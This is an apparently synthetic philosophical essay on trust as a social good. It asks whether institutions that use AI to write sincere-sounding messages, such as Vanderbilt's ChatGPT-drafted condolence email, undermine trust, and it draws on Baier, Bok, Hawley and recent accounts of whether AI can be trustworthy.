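# Trust as a social good, and whether AI systems that simulate sincerity and care undermine trust in institutions

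## Why trust is called a social good, and what AI systems put at issue

Annette Baier's philosophy paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes how people who trust someone depend on that person's good will, and so accept that the person could harm something they care about. People place much of this trust in institutions such as hospitals, courts and universities, which are lasting bodies of roles and rules that people deal with through their members. Patients, for example, have to trust much of what a hospital tells them because they cannot check it. Philosophers have described such trust as a good that a whole society shares and that careless or dishonest people can spoil. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, any institution has been able to use AI to write a warm, sincere-sounding message in seconds. People disagree about whether this practice damages the trust that institutions depend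 on.

A small scandal at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee illustrates the dispute. On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students and wounded five others at Michigan State University. Three days later the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed its students a message of consolation. The message, signed by two deans and a graduate student, called the killings a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) quotes the small print near their names: "(Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023)." Academic authors use "personal communication" to cite a letter or a conversation, so the note credited the program much as it would a colleague.

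Rachael Perrotta reported the story the next day in the student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). Samuel Lu, a second-year student, told her he could hardly take the message seriously when its sender "didn't even take the time to put their genuine thoughts and feelings into words". Bethanie Stauffer, who had graduated the year before, saw "a sick and twisted irony" in leaving a message about togetherness to a computer. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT's use in condolence email after Michigan State University shooting angers students* quoted another student, who thought the university had written "merely out of obligation, rather than a genuine care". That evening Nicole Joseph, the associate dean who had signed first, apologised for "poor judgment". The dean of the college, Camilla Benbow, said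 the email had skipped the usual review. CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* reported that Joseph and the other dean who had signed went on temporary leave.

Hardly anyone objected to what the email recommended, and Joseph stood by its message of inclusivity when apologizing. The email seemed careless, since it referred to several "Michigan shootings" when there had been one, and it mentioned Peabody only once. But the students' complaint was about whether anyone had meant the words, because they had taken a letter of condolence as evidence that somebody was sorry.

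Perrotta also reports that the doubt spread to other messages. Sexton, a final-year student, wondered whether the university would do the same after the death of a student or a member of staff. The Hustler's staff ran the email through a detector that OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, had just released, then tested a message about the shooting from the dean of students and Joseph's apology. The tool rated both of those as unlikely to be machine-written, but OpenAI warned that it recognised only 26% of AI-written text, so the results were weak evidence that a person had written them. Jackson Davis, also in his final year, called the affair "more of a mask-off moment than any sort of revelation". He already thought university statements were empty, so he had little trust in the administration to lose. These reactions come from a few students whom reporters quoted because they were angry, and they don't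 show how most of the college felt.

### A good that people hold in common

Calling trust a social good means that its benefits reach people who did nothing to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* divides the goods of trust into those for the person trusting, the person trusted and society. They include easier cooperation, since people who trust one another can stop checking up on one another, and most knowledge, since almost all of it rests on other people's word. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions benefits from a general habit of answering such questions honestly, which many other people keep up. The encyclopedia describes a social climate of trust in this sense. The climate affects how trustworthy people tend to be. It also affects the attitude a sensible person starts from, because nobody has time to investigate everyone they deal with.

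The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the idea its best-known form in *Lying* (1978). In a sentence that Time magazine quoted, she called trust "a social good to be protected just as much as the air we breathe" and the water we drink. Baier took up the comparison eight years later, writing that people live in a climate of trust and "notice it as we notice air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted". In one of her examples, shoppers give no thought to trusting the food on a grocer's shelves until someone poisons it. They may then keep buying there because they have to eat, but with suspicion. Bok returned to the comparison in *Common Values* (1995), in a passage that The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010) reprints. She argued that damage to trust resembles damage to the atmosphere because it accumulates and is hard to undo.

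The comparison with air also explains who bears the harm of a lie. Robert Fullinwider sets out Bok's reasoning in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007). If people did not generally tell the truth, everyone would have to find out everything at first hand, and could not even learn how to, since education consists largely of believing what teachers and books tell you. Everyone therefore gains from the general practice of truth-telling. A liar gains from it twice, because a lie works only on people who expect the truth. Liars want others to keep up the practice while making an exception of themselves, which makes them what economists call free riders. The liar gets all the benefit of the lie, while everyone becomes a little more doubtful of what people say and honest speakers have to work harder to be believed. In the same way, an institution that sends misleading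 messages bears only a small part of the distrust it causes, just as a factory that pollutes the air breathes only a small part of its own smoke.

Bok's argument is about lies, which Fullinwider defines as statements that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The Peabody email contained no obvious lie. Its writers presumably did believe that people should look after one another, and they disclosed where the wording came from. If the email damaged trust, it did so by violating the expectation that people who write words of sympathy feel some. Extending Bok's case for protecting truthfulness to that expectation would require a further argument.

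Not every loss of trust is a harm. Baier (1986) warned that exploitation and conspiracy, like justice and fellowship, do better in an atmosphere of trust, and that breaking up trust can be a proper moral aim. In *Trust*, a pair of lectures at Princeton, Baier (1991) gave the example of a death squad, whose members may be entirely trustworthy towards one another. Her milder example is closer to condolence emails: firms that use a paternalistic show of concern to make exploitation more acceptable to their workers. The friendly feeling in such a firm can hide the exploitation for years. Bok wrote that pure trust would serve people no better than an atmosphere of pure oxygen, so she too allowed for some distrust.

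So a survey that finds falling trust doesn't by itself show damage. Much depends on whether the institutions were trustworthy. If the office at Peabody did care about its students and the small print led them to think it didn't, the students lost something of value. But if Davis was right about academic bureaucracy, they learned something true from the small print.

### Systems that write to people

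ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. Claude and Gemini are later examples from other companies. The model calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is finished. In training, a computer runs the model over a huge amount of writing and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or piece that actually came next. That writing includes letters of condolence, apologies and notes from kind doctors, and a model that has learned to predict such texts can also produce them.

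A model with only this first training is poor at answering questions. It may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on human ratings, a process often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers, so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure rewards whatever raters approve of, so if they prefer a considerate tone, the answers become more considerate in tone, whether or not anything in the model amounts to consideration.

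Asking the system does not settle that last point. In its coverage of the Vanderbilt email, the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters mentioned that ChatGPT had told McClatchy News in an interview that it sounded conversational on purpose, to help it connect with users. ChatGPT produced that reply by the same process of picking likely words, so the reply is weak evidence of any purpose.

Institutions now use these systems in their correspondence. In medicine, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 19% of US physicians use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals, up from 9% in 2024. The physicians ranked a duty to tell patients about AI use last among seven regulations that might increase their own trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. This suggests that such a duty would do little to persuade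 them to use the tools, not that they oppose it. In local government, answering residents' questions and resolving their problems ranked among the top three uses of AI in a survey from April and May 2026, reported by Smart Cities Dive.

Using AI to draft emails has become common in universities since Joseph's apology. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, collected 1,960 survey responses in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, found that 62% of respondents had used AI to draft emails in the previous six months. When asked which risks of AI at work were most urgent, 55% chose misinformation, the most common answer, and only 17% chose a loss of trust among the people their institution serves.

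*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 language models had written or altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations ones. None of these figures measures how many of the messages expressed sympathy or concern. A drafted email may confirm a room booking, but a reply to a patient often goes to someone who is frightened, under the doctor's name.

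### The argument in five premises

The worry that the Vanderbilt students voiced becomes an argument about institutions in general when someone spells out its steps. There are five.

1. Trust in institutions includes an expectation of good will. Students expect a dean's office to be competent, and they also expect it to mind what happens to them. Baier's Princeton lectures describe a university as a chain of such trust, running from its trustees through the president and provost to the deans, each with matters to decide that no rule decides for them.

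2. AI systems produce the signs of sincerity and care without being known to have either. Sincerity here means a match between what a speaker expresses and what the speaker believes or feels. Words that express concern, when they come from a process not known to involve any, are simulated care.

3. People respond to the signs. A reader cannot inspect a sender's feelings and has to infer them from wording, tone and apparent effort. A message that has the right wording and tone will therefore tend to win the trust that real concern would win.

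4. Once people know or suspect that a machine produced the signs, the signs lose credit, sincere ones included. A dean who sits up late over a letter to bereaved students then has to reckon with readers who wonder whether she wrote it.

5. That loss reaches the institutions. Doubt about a message becomes doubt about the office that sent it, then about the university, and perhaps about universities.

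It would follow that institutions that send simulated care weaken the trust that they and others depend on. The argument needs all five steps. If patients relied on a hospital only for competent treatment, a machine-written letter of sympathy would not affect anything they relied on. If readers skimmed past kind words, it would hardly matter whether a person or a machine wrote them. And if people doubted only the one email, a university could apologise, as Vanderbilt's college did, and carry on much as before. The harm also depends on discovery. Until people suspect something, simulated care may even raise trust, and the students at Peabody found out only because the office told them in small print.

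## Baier's account of trust and her test for when trust is decent

The first of the five premises, that trust in institutions includes an expectation of good will, rests on the account of trust Baier developed in *Trust and Antitrust*. She developed it because she thought moral philosophers had neglected trust. They had written at length about promises and contracts, which suit adults of roughly equal power who can say in advance what each will do for the other. An infant cannot make a contract with its parents. For most of history married women and slaves could make few contracts either, though husbands trusted their wives to bring up the children and slaveowners trusted slaves to cook their food. Baier wanted an account that also covered unequal relationships like these. Patients and taxpayers also deal with institutions much more powerful than they are.

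### Trusting and relying

People can depend on one another's behaviour in many ways without trusting one another. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he did not keep his hours for their sake. Similarly, a comedian depends on the audience's sense of humour and a blackmailer depends on the victim's fear, without trusting the audience or the victim.

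Baier holds that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their good will. Mere reliance may rest on their habits, their fear, or a motive that has nothing to do with us. Trust and reliance often go together. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's interest in his profits to make him guard his shelves against poisoners, and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as that wish doesn't get in the way of his profits. If a poisoning ends their trust in other shoppers, they can still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

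This is why a person can betray someone's trust but only disappoint someone's reliance. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells bad food shows his customers how little they matter to him, and that hurts in a way that a stopped clock does not. Hinchman shows in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that betrayal doesn't require a disappointing result. If Ann trusts Bob to do something and he does it only because somebody forces him to, he has betrayed her trust even though she got what she was counting on. Similarly, the Vanderbilt students objected to the email while mostly accepting what it recommended.

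Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", then adds a lack of good will in brackets. Few patients suspect hospital staff of wishing them harm, but many have wondered whether anyone there cares what happens to them. Baier counts such indifference as a failure of good will. She says reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in someone's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. An institution can therefore fail the people who trust it without any malice. The student who thought Vanderbilt had written "merely out of obligation" was accusing it of indifference.

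Trust in this sense doesn't have to be a decision. People can trust someone without noticing that they do, and the person they trust may not know it or may not want to be trusted.

### What people hand over

After her first definition, Baier describes trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing, C. She follows John Locke, who treated trusting as a kind of entrusting. Nobody can look after everything they care about alone, whether it is their health, their children or their reputation. Anyone well placed to look after such a thing, such as a surgeon, is also well placed to damage it. B can be a firm or a nation as well as a person, so the account covers trust in institutions.

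The third place, the thing entrusted, limits what the trusted person may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind the intention, the babysitter has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted only the child's care for the evening, not the decoration of the house. In another of her examples, someone seizes a reader from behind in a dark library and explains that it was for the reader's own good, as a lesson in caution. The reader had trusted the other people there with her peace and safety, and had not asked anyone to improve her character. To be trustworthy, then, a person needs both good will and an understanding of what the other has entrusted to them.

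Within those limits the trusted person needs discretion, meaning freedom to judge what should be done. Even a child sent to post a letter needs a little. Authorities in Washington have sealed mailboxes for security on Inauguration Day, and a sensible child who finds one sealed brings the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. A patient leaves far more to a surgeon. Discretion makes trust useful, since the patient doesn't know how to do the operation, but it also makes trust dangerous. A surgeon who was careless can claim to have made an honest judgement that turned out badly, and the patient may go on trusting and suffer further harm. So Baier says that people who trust someone with discretion also trust that person not to mislead them about how it was used.

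In her Princeton lectures, Baier emphasized the difference between trust and predictability. She used a John Updike story in which a father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a pool and then fails to catch him. Harold's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she is much more predictable, since anyone who endangers her child can expect a slap. Baier found this less strange than Updike's narrator did, because Harold had seen his father's affection and thought of the fall as a mistake.

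Another of her examples is a man who has given his bank a standing order to send someone the same flowers every birthday. The flowers will arrive unless the bank collapses, but anyone who therefore said they trusted him to remember the date would be speaking ironically or sourly. Baier saw the same fault in university administrators who respond to every budget crisis by cutting all departments equally, which lets them avoid their duty to think about what the university needs. A condolence letter that a dean's office generates with AI and sends without further thought resembles the flowers. A dean who revised an AI draft with particular students in mind would be doing something different, even if much of the AI's wording remained.

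Some philosophers think the three-place form leaves out the most basic kind of trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a survey of the field, reports Paul Faulkner's objection that an infant simply trusts its mother, without thinking about what it trusts her with. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, saying that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra by starting with the things he loves her for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones similarly objects that such analyses miss a "basal trust" that terror often undermines.

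Baier conceded part of this in advance. There are people we would not trust with anything, she wrote, and we don't reach that view by considering our possessions one by one. Distrust of institutions is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says they don't trust a hospital may mean that they wouldn't let it replace their hip, or that they wouldn't believe anything anyone there told them.

### The expressibility test

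Exploiters also benefit from trust, so Baier wanted a test for whether trust is decent. She developed it through the example of an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the care of the children to his wife. He cannot supervise her all day, so he has to give her discretion. This is sensible as long as he has no reason to suspect that she has strong motives that conflict with what he wants for the children.

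Suppose he does come to suspect some. Perhaps she is bringing up the daughters to be "patriarch-toppling Amazons". He might still sensibly trust her, because he controls the money and could take the children away, and he expects these threats to keep her other motives in check. If he thought fear was her only motive, he would no longer be trusting her, only relying on his power over her. She might sensibly go on as a dutiful wife, or she might break his trust and rely on hiding it. The marriage could be stable for years on these terms, but Baier says something in it is "morally rotten".

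Baier's first version of the test follows from the example. A trust relationship is decent if it can continue without successful threats against the trusted person and without that person successfully covering up breaches of trust.

She then argues that threats and concealment both rely on something in the other person that weakens once that person learns of the reliance. If the husband discovers that his wife is counting on him not to notice, he will start to look. If the wife realises that he is counting on her fear, and she has normal pride, she will look for ways to make herself less vulnerable to him. More generally, a relationship is bad to the extent that the qualities in each party on which the other depends to keep it going "would be weakened by the knowledge that the other relies on them". Baier calls this a version of an expressibility test, because people must be able to tell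 each other their reasons for trusting without destroying the trust.

Love, a shared concern for something, and professional pride all pass Baier's test. A nurse who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work will probably take more pride in it. Fear and gullibility normally fail. Baier was less sure about good nature and generosity. Some people don't mind others counting on their generosity, but a person who gets nothing back may well stop giving after learning that a friend had planned on it. An institution that needs its readers not to know who wrote its letters is counting on their ignorance, and experimenters can measure how trust changes when the readers find out.

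A reader of the paper objected that Baier had gone back to treating trust as a contract with all its terms spelled out. Baier replied that a contract spells out the services each side will provide, while her test leaves them as vague as they usually are. Only the motives each side depends on have to survive exposure. A hospital can pass the test without listing everything its nurses will do for a patient.

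The test has exceptions. Fear of the police is part of what keeps people from open crime. Everyone knows this, and trust would suffer if the fear disappeared. People also accept that intelligence officers know things the public does not, and learning that the officers rely on this ignorance need not upset anyone's trust in them to protect the country. A tax office is probably partly like the police, because taxpayers know that it relies on their fear of penalties, and knowing this does not make them less afraid.

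Baier also assumes that people have enough pride to resent being used. If that is false, she admits, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". This is a weakness when the test is applied to simulated care. If people grew so used to machine-written sympathy that they no longer minded it, the practice would pass, whether they had come to see it as harmless or had merely stopped hoping for anything better.

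Baier names two further faults in the test. It applies to only two parties at a time, while real trust comes in networks. A patient's trust in a surgeon, for example, depends on trust in the medical school, the regulator and the nurses. The test also barely applies to brief encounters, such as those between strangers in a library. Baier suspected that the two faults were connected and that a test for the whole network would also cover brief encounters, but she did not supply one. Both faults limit the test's use in judging institutional messages, because a hospital patient may deal with dozens of people in a week and an email from a dean takes about a minute to read.

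The paper ends with a warning about using the test at all. Baier writes that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots were healthy before anyone looked. She suggests using the test only where some distrust already exists. But she adds that people who leave their trust unexamined are making a very risky bet on the justice of the arrangements they live under.

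### Rival accounts, tried on a hospital and a tax office

Most of Baier's critics agree that trust is more than reliance but disagree with her about what else it involves. Hospitals and tax offices are useful cases for comparing their proposals, since patients often hope for concern and few taxpayers expect any.

Baier's account is hard to apply to a tax office. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Onora O'Neill and others that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them. Baier has a partial answer, because she requires only good will that is "perhaps minimal". On accounts like hers, the good will may also be directed at the thing entrusted instead of the person who entrusts it. A tax official who never thinks about any particular taxpayer may still care about getting assessments right. This good will is limited, but a taxpayer could reasonably count on it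 and resent its absence.

Richard Holton objects that counting on someone's good will is not enough for trust. A confidence trickster counts on the victim's kindness to get the money, but doesn't trust the victim. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley imagines Bernard Madoff, the financier who defrauded thousands of investors, telling a kind woman that a wonderful deal will collapse without her money. If she turns him down he may be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Holton's solution was that trusting someone means relying on them from a "participant stance", the attitude we take towards responsible persons. Cogley thinks this is too broad. Drivers at a four-way stop rely on one another as people with reasons for obeying the rules, yet a driver who gets cut off feels angry, not betrayed.

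Cogley revises the account by saying that people who trust believe the other person *owes* them good will because of a relationship between them. Friends and parents owe it, but a victim doesn't owe it to a swindler. On this view, to feel betrayed is to feel that someone has violated such a relationship. The question is then which institutions owe good will to the people they deal with. Cogley suggests that doctors may owe it to patients. He is more doubtful about dry cleaners, whose customers are angry about a torn shirt but don't usually feel betrayed. A hospital seems closer to the friend and a tax office closer to the dry cleaner. A hospital that sent out warm letters because they made patients less likely to complain would be using the patients' good will much as Madoff used his victim's.

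Karen Jones's 1996 account of trust kept good will and added an expectation. As Cogley quotes her, trust is optimism that another person's good will and competence will cover one's dealings with them, together with an expectation that they will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that one is counting on them. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome, since few people mind being thought well of but they may object to being counted on. Jones holds that the optimism is a feeling and that it affects how people interpret evidence. Othello, for example, trusts Iago and so cannot see a plot that is obvious to the audience.

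Cogley replies that a belief can distort judgement too, as when people who find someone likeable assume that the person has other virtues. He also thinks optimism is too weak to count as trust. A wife who stops checking on an unfaithful husband because she hopes he has changed, without really believing it, is gambling on him but doesn't yet trust him.

Jones's addition suits a hospital well, since a patient who presses the call button at night expects her need for help to be a reason in itself for the nurse to come. It suits a tax office badly, because an official moved by one taxpayer's hopes of leniency would be unfair to all the others. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) argues that responsiveness is the wrong model for trust in politics because it fails to distinguish trust from reliance or from distrust, and that commitment is a better model.

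Jones herself later gave up on good will but kept the idea of responsiveness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. People often trust without expecting good will in the sense of friendly feeling, and if the term covers any positive motive, it becomes what she called a "meaningless catchall". In 1996 she had also argued that only things with wills can be trusted, which in her view included firms and government bodies but not machinery. C. Thi Nguyen rejects this limit in his account of trust in objects.

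Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who plans to eat the leftovers relies on the colleague, but the colleague has promised nothing and betrays nobody by bringing less one day. If the two have agreed to eat together and the colleague knows the other is looking forward to it, the colleague should apologize for bringing less.

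Hawley based her main argument on distrust. She imagined an honourable opponent who wants her in prison for crimes she did not commit. This person bears her ill will, and she could not rely on them for help. Yet she need not distrust them, because they are honest and open in everything they do. In her view, we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but decline to rely on them to keep it. On this view, expecting no good will from a tax office does not amount to distrusting it.

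Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts the idea of commitment but thinks Hawley rejected too much. Suppose a friend promises to come to the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to somebody else. She has kept her commitment to you by accident, which doesn't show that she is trustworthy. Bennett therefore requires that the person act because of the commitment.

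Hawley also doubted whether anyone can trust a group. In her view, resentment that seems to target an organisation really targets particular people in it, or the wider society. Others have argued that a company cannot feel the pain of the people it has harmed, so anger at it is more like anger at a broken machine. Bennett grants that this may be right about resentment but denies that it settles the question of trust. People can stay confident in an institution's commitments even when all its staff change, or when they know none of the staff. They can also admire everyone who works in a place and still expect its bureaucracy to defeat them. Bennett concludes that people make judgements about the institution itself. To deserve trust, it has to be able to take on commitments, act on them and respond to reasons, and he thinks many organisations can do all three.

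Hawley's commitment account fits a tax office better than accounts based on good will. Taxpayers expect the office to apply the law equally and keep their records private, and if it does, it hardly matters to them who or what wrote its letters. For a hospital, the answer depends on what it has undertaken to do. If it has promised only competent treatment, sympathy is an extra. But a letter telling a bereaved family that the staff are there for them comes close to being a commitment, and the family may act on it. If nobody at the hospital intends to do anything further, then on Hawley's account the hospital has let the family down, whatever anyone there felt.

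Unlike Hawley, Russell Hardin requires trustworthy people to have a particular motive, which is self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that they have their own interest in keeping a relationship going, and so make the other person's interests part of their own. He called this encapsulated interest. His account has the advantage of applying where people know little about one another's motives beyond self-interest, as is usually the case between strangers doing business. A hospital that competes for patients would have this kind of reason to treat them well, but a tax office would have much less, since taxpayers cannot choose another one.

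The encyclopedia answers Hardin with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently so that they will stay and he can have sexual daydreams about them. He would count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. He would also fail Baier's test, because he needs them not to find out. Hardin's account would also allow a hospital to count as trustworthy if it sent machine-written sympathy to keep patients from going elsewhere, as long as it looked after enough of their interests. Patients who learned the reason would face the same question as the employer's staff about whether to still call the hospital trustworthy.

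All these accounts, including Baier's, describe trust mainly from the side of the person who gives it. Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, thinks this is a mistake. He begins with a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). Pedro, a boy from a brutal street gang, is in a juvenile rehabilitation programme, and its principal sends him on an errand alone with a 50-peso note. Nothing stops Pedro from running off with it. He means to do the errand, but another gang member robs him outside the gates, and he is too ashamed to go back. Hertzberg suggests that Pedro would probably have pocketed the money if the principal had just left it on a desk, but losing it was unbearable because the principal had trusted him with it.

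Hertzberg concludes that trusting someone puts that person under an obligation, which is stronger the fewer outside reasons the truster has. The principal had every reason to distrust Pedro, and Pedro knew it. Someone who picks a messenger because his behaviour is predictable gives him no extra reason to be honest. Hertzberg therefore thinks Baier's test favours the wrong relationships, those in which each side could give its reasons. He thinks a relationship is less one of trust the more such reasons enter into it.

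Hertzberg is partly unfair to Baier. He attributes to her the view that a child who trusts its parents without evidence trusts them unsoundly, but she says that an infant's trust normally doesn't have to be won and lasts until something destroys it. He also quotes her remark that breaking trust would be wrong in itself only if most familiar kinds of trust were morally sound, and takes it as a demand for evidence. But the remark comes straight after a sentence about women, workers and former slaves, and concerns whether their relationships were just.

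His main point still holds after these corrections, and it adds something Baier says little about. A patient's trust can make a tired nurse take more trouble, if the nurse knows about it. Hertzberg allows that this can happen at a distance too. A newly elected president hasn't met most of the people who voted for her, but she is aware of their claims on her. Similarly, a tax official can know that strangers depend on her to be fair. When a hospital's system writes to a grieving family and no member of staff reads the letter or the reply, the family may be trusting people who don't know that anyone has trusted them.

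## Whether an artificial agent can be trustworthy or only reliable

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust both the technology and the organisations that build and use it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts the aim of trust in the organisations but rejects the aim of trust in the technology. His paper is the standard statement of the view that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. If he is right, a patient who trusts a language model in Baier's sense is making a mistake even when its advice is good, and any good will behind a hospital's machine-written letter has to come from the hospital.

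### The case against trustworthy machines

Ryan argues that a trustworthy person must be able to act out of good will, or at least answer for what they do. Present AI systems can do neither, so on this view they are at most reliable. Calling them trustworthy then misleads people about what the systems are and shifts responsibility away from the companies that make them.

Ryan supports the first step by comparing three kinds of theory. On what he calls rational accounts, trusting someone just means predicting what they will do, so an AI system can count as trusted. He replies that these accounts describe only reliance. For example, women may rely on a sexist employer who treats them well because he fears legal penalties. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, also require good will from the trusted party. Normative accounts require the trusted party to understand what they ought to do and to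 be a fit target for blame if they don't do it.

Ryan thinks AI systems fail both of the stronger requirements. Nothing matters to them, so nobody's trust can motivate them. On blame, he discusses a story by Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, but the robot will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software gave it no choice. Ryan concludes that a machine can disappoint people but not betray them.

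The point about responsibility is a reply to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan finds this unacceptable in practice. If a self-driving car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's autonomy. Firms are already responsible for other products that behave in ways they didn't intend.

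### Whether present systems lack good will

Few people in this debate dispute that today's AI systems lack good will, but some of Ryan's reasons for saying so are out of date. He was writing about "narrow AI", built for particular tasks, and he described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed. Nobody writes a language model's words of sympathy in advance. That removes one argument against the model having good will, but it isn't evidence that the model has any, because training rewards a considerate tone whether or not good will is behind it.

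Dorsch and Deroy (2024) offer a better argument in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*. They hold that trusting people means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they distinguish obeying a rule from being guided by a norm. Jupiter obeys the laws of physics, but a child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong is guided by a norm. To be guided by a norm, one must either feel its pull or understand it as a norm.

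Dorsch and Deroy deny that present AI systems can feel emotion or understand norms. On a widely held view, emotion is partly physiological and belongs to creatures that have to keep their bodies in balance to survive. AI systems have no such bodies. To understand a norm, a system would have to represent it as a norm, something that might or might not suit the case. Their claim about norms is harder to assess for a language model, which can write a plausible paragraph on why a norm applies and when it doesn't. But Dorsch and Deroy point out that a developer could tune a system to produce text that looks like a reason without the system grasping any reason, so such a paragraph is weak evidence either way.

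They allow that future systems may be different. The argument about simulated care is compatible with that possibility, because it depends only on the weaker claim that no one has established that the process behind the words involves concern.

### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, challenge Ryan more directly by denying that trustworthiness requires good will or answerability. They think these requirements are modelled too closely on human beings. People sensibly ask whether a particular self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if no car has a will.

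Their own account has two parts. The first is that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a thing if their disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it is as strong as possible, and others are more or less trustworthy depending on how close they come to this. How close someone must come to count as trustworthy varies with the conversation. A patient and a hospital's investors may mean different things when they call a doctor trustworthy.

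The second part explains how a machine could have obligations. Things with functions can work well or badly. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood, and it malfunctions if it doesn't. Hearts got this function from their history, since pumping blood benefited our ancestors and so helps explain why hearts still exist. Simion and Kelp call this an etiological function. Artefacts also have design functions, which come from their designers' intentions. A knife has both kinds of function. Its maker meant it to cut, and people kept making knives because they cut well.

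An AI system's design function can differ from its etiological function. Suppose a company designs an AI system for diagnosing cancer that cannot recognise the simplest tumours. The system works exactly as designed, but people keep using systems of this kind because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp say that the etiological function overrides the design function, so the system is failing its obligations and is less trustworthy than one that finds simple tumours. They use the same case against adapting Hawley's commitment account to AI. If a machine's commitments were whatever its designers built in, this system would keep all of its commitments.

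The account also explains why certain items appear on official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. A system that scores people's creditworthiness should plausibly be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system may not need to explain itself to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

Critics doubted that a function can impose an obligation at all. Dong-yong Choi objected that a system may have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that they never claimed otherwise. A satnav that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation by guiding nobody, because it ought to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarifies the claim but leaves a gap, because "ought" has two senses. A satnav ought to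 give the right route in the sense that it is faulty if it doesn't, whereas a friend who has promised someone directions owes them to that person.

J. Adam Carter raised a dilemma about which functions count. If only representing the world accurately counts, the account covers diagnostic systems but leaves out many others, such as AlphaCode, which is optimised to write useful computer programs. None of these would qualify as trustworthy, which seems too harsh. If every function counts, the account is too generous. YouTube's recommender system is optimised to keep people watching, so it would count as maximally trustworthy if it did this perfectly, even while spreading conspiracy theories.

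Kelp and Simion count every function and accept the result. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. Likewise, a gang member who promptly carries out a killing the boss ordered is a trustworthy gang member. On their view, morality governs whether and how people should use the recommender but does not affect how trustworthy it is.

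Kelp and Simion's account leaves out Baier's question of who has entrusted what to whom. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss but not to the person he kills. Similarly, a viewer who trusts YouTube's recommendations hasn't entrusted YouTube with keeping her on the site. If a hospital keeps a system because its sympathetic letters reduce complaints, the system could be highly trustworthy at reducing them on Kelp and Simion's account, but a bereaved family couldn't learn from this whether to trust the letter.

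### Whether machines can betray

Fei Song, another critic, argued that the function account implies that machines can betray people. If trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, and AI systems can deserve trust, then they can betray people. Song found this implausible and maintained that present systems are only reliable.

Kelp and Simion first reply that the inference is doubtful, because being trustworthy doesn't guarantee that trust is permissible. If a practical joker fills a neighbourhood with evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is a crook, nobody there should trust that person.

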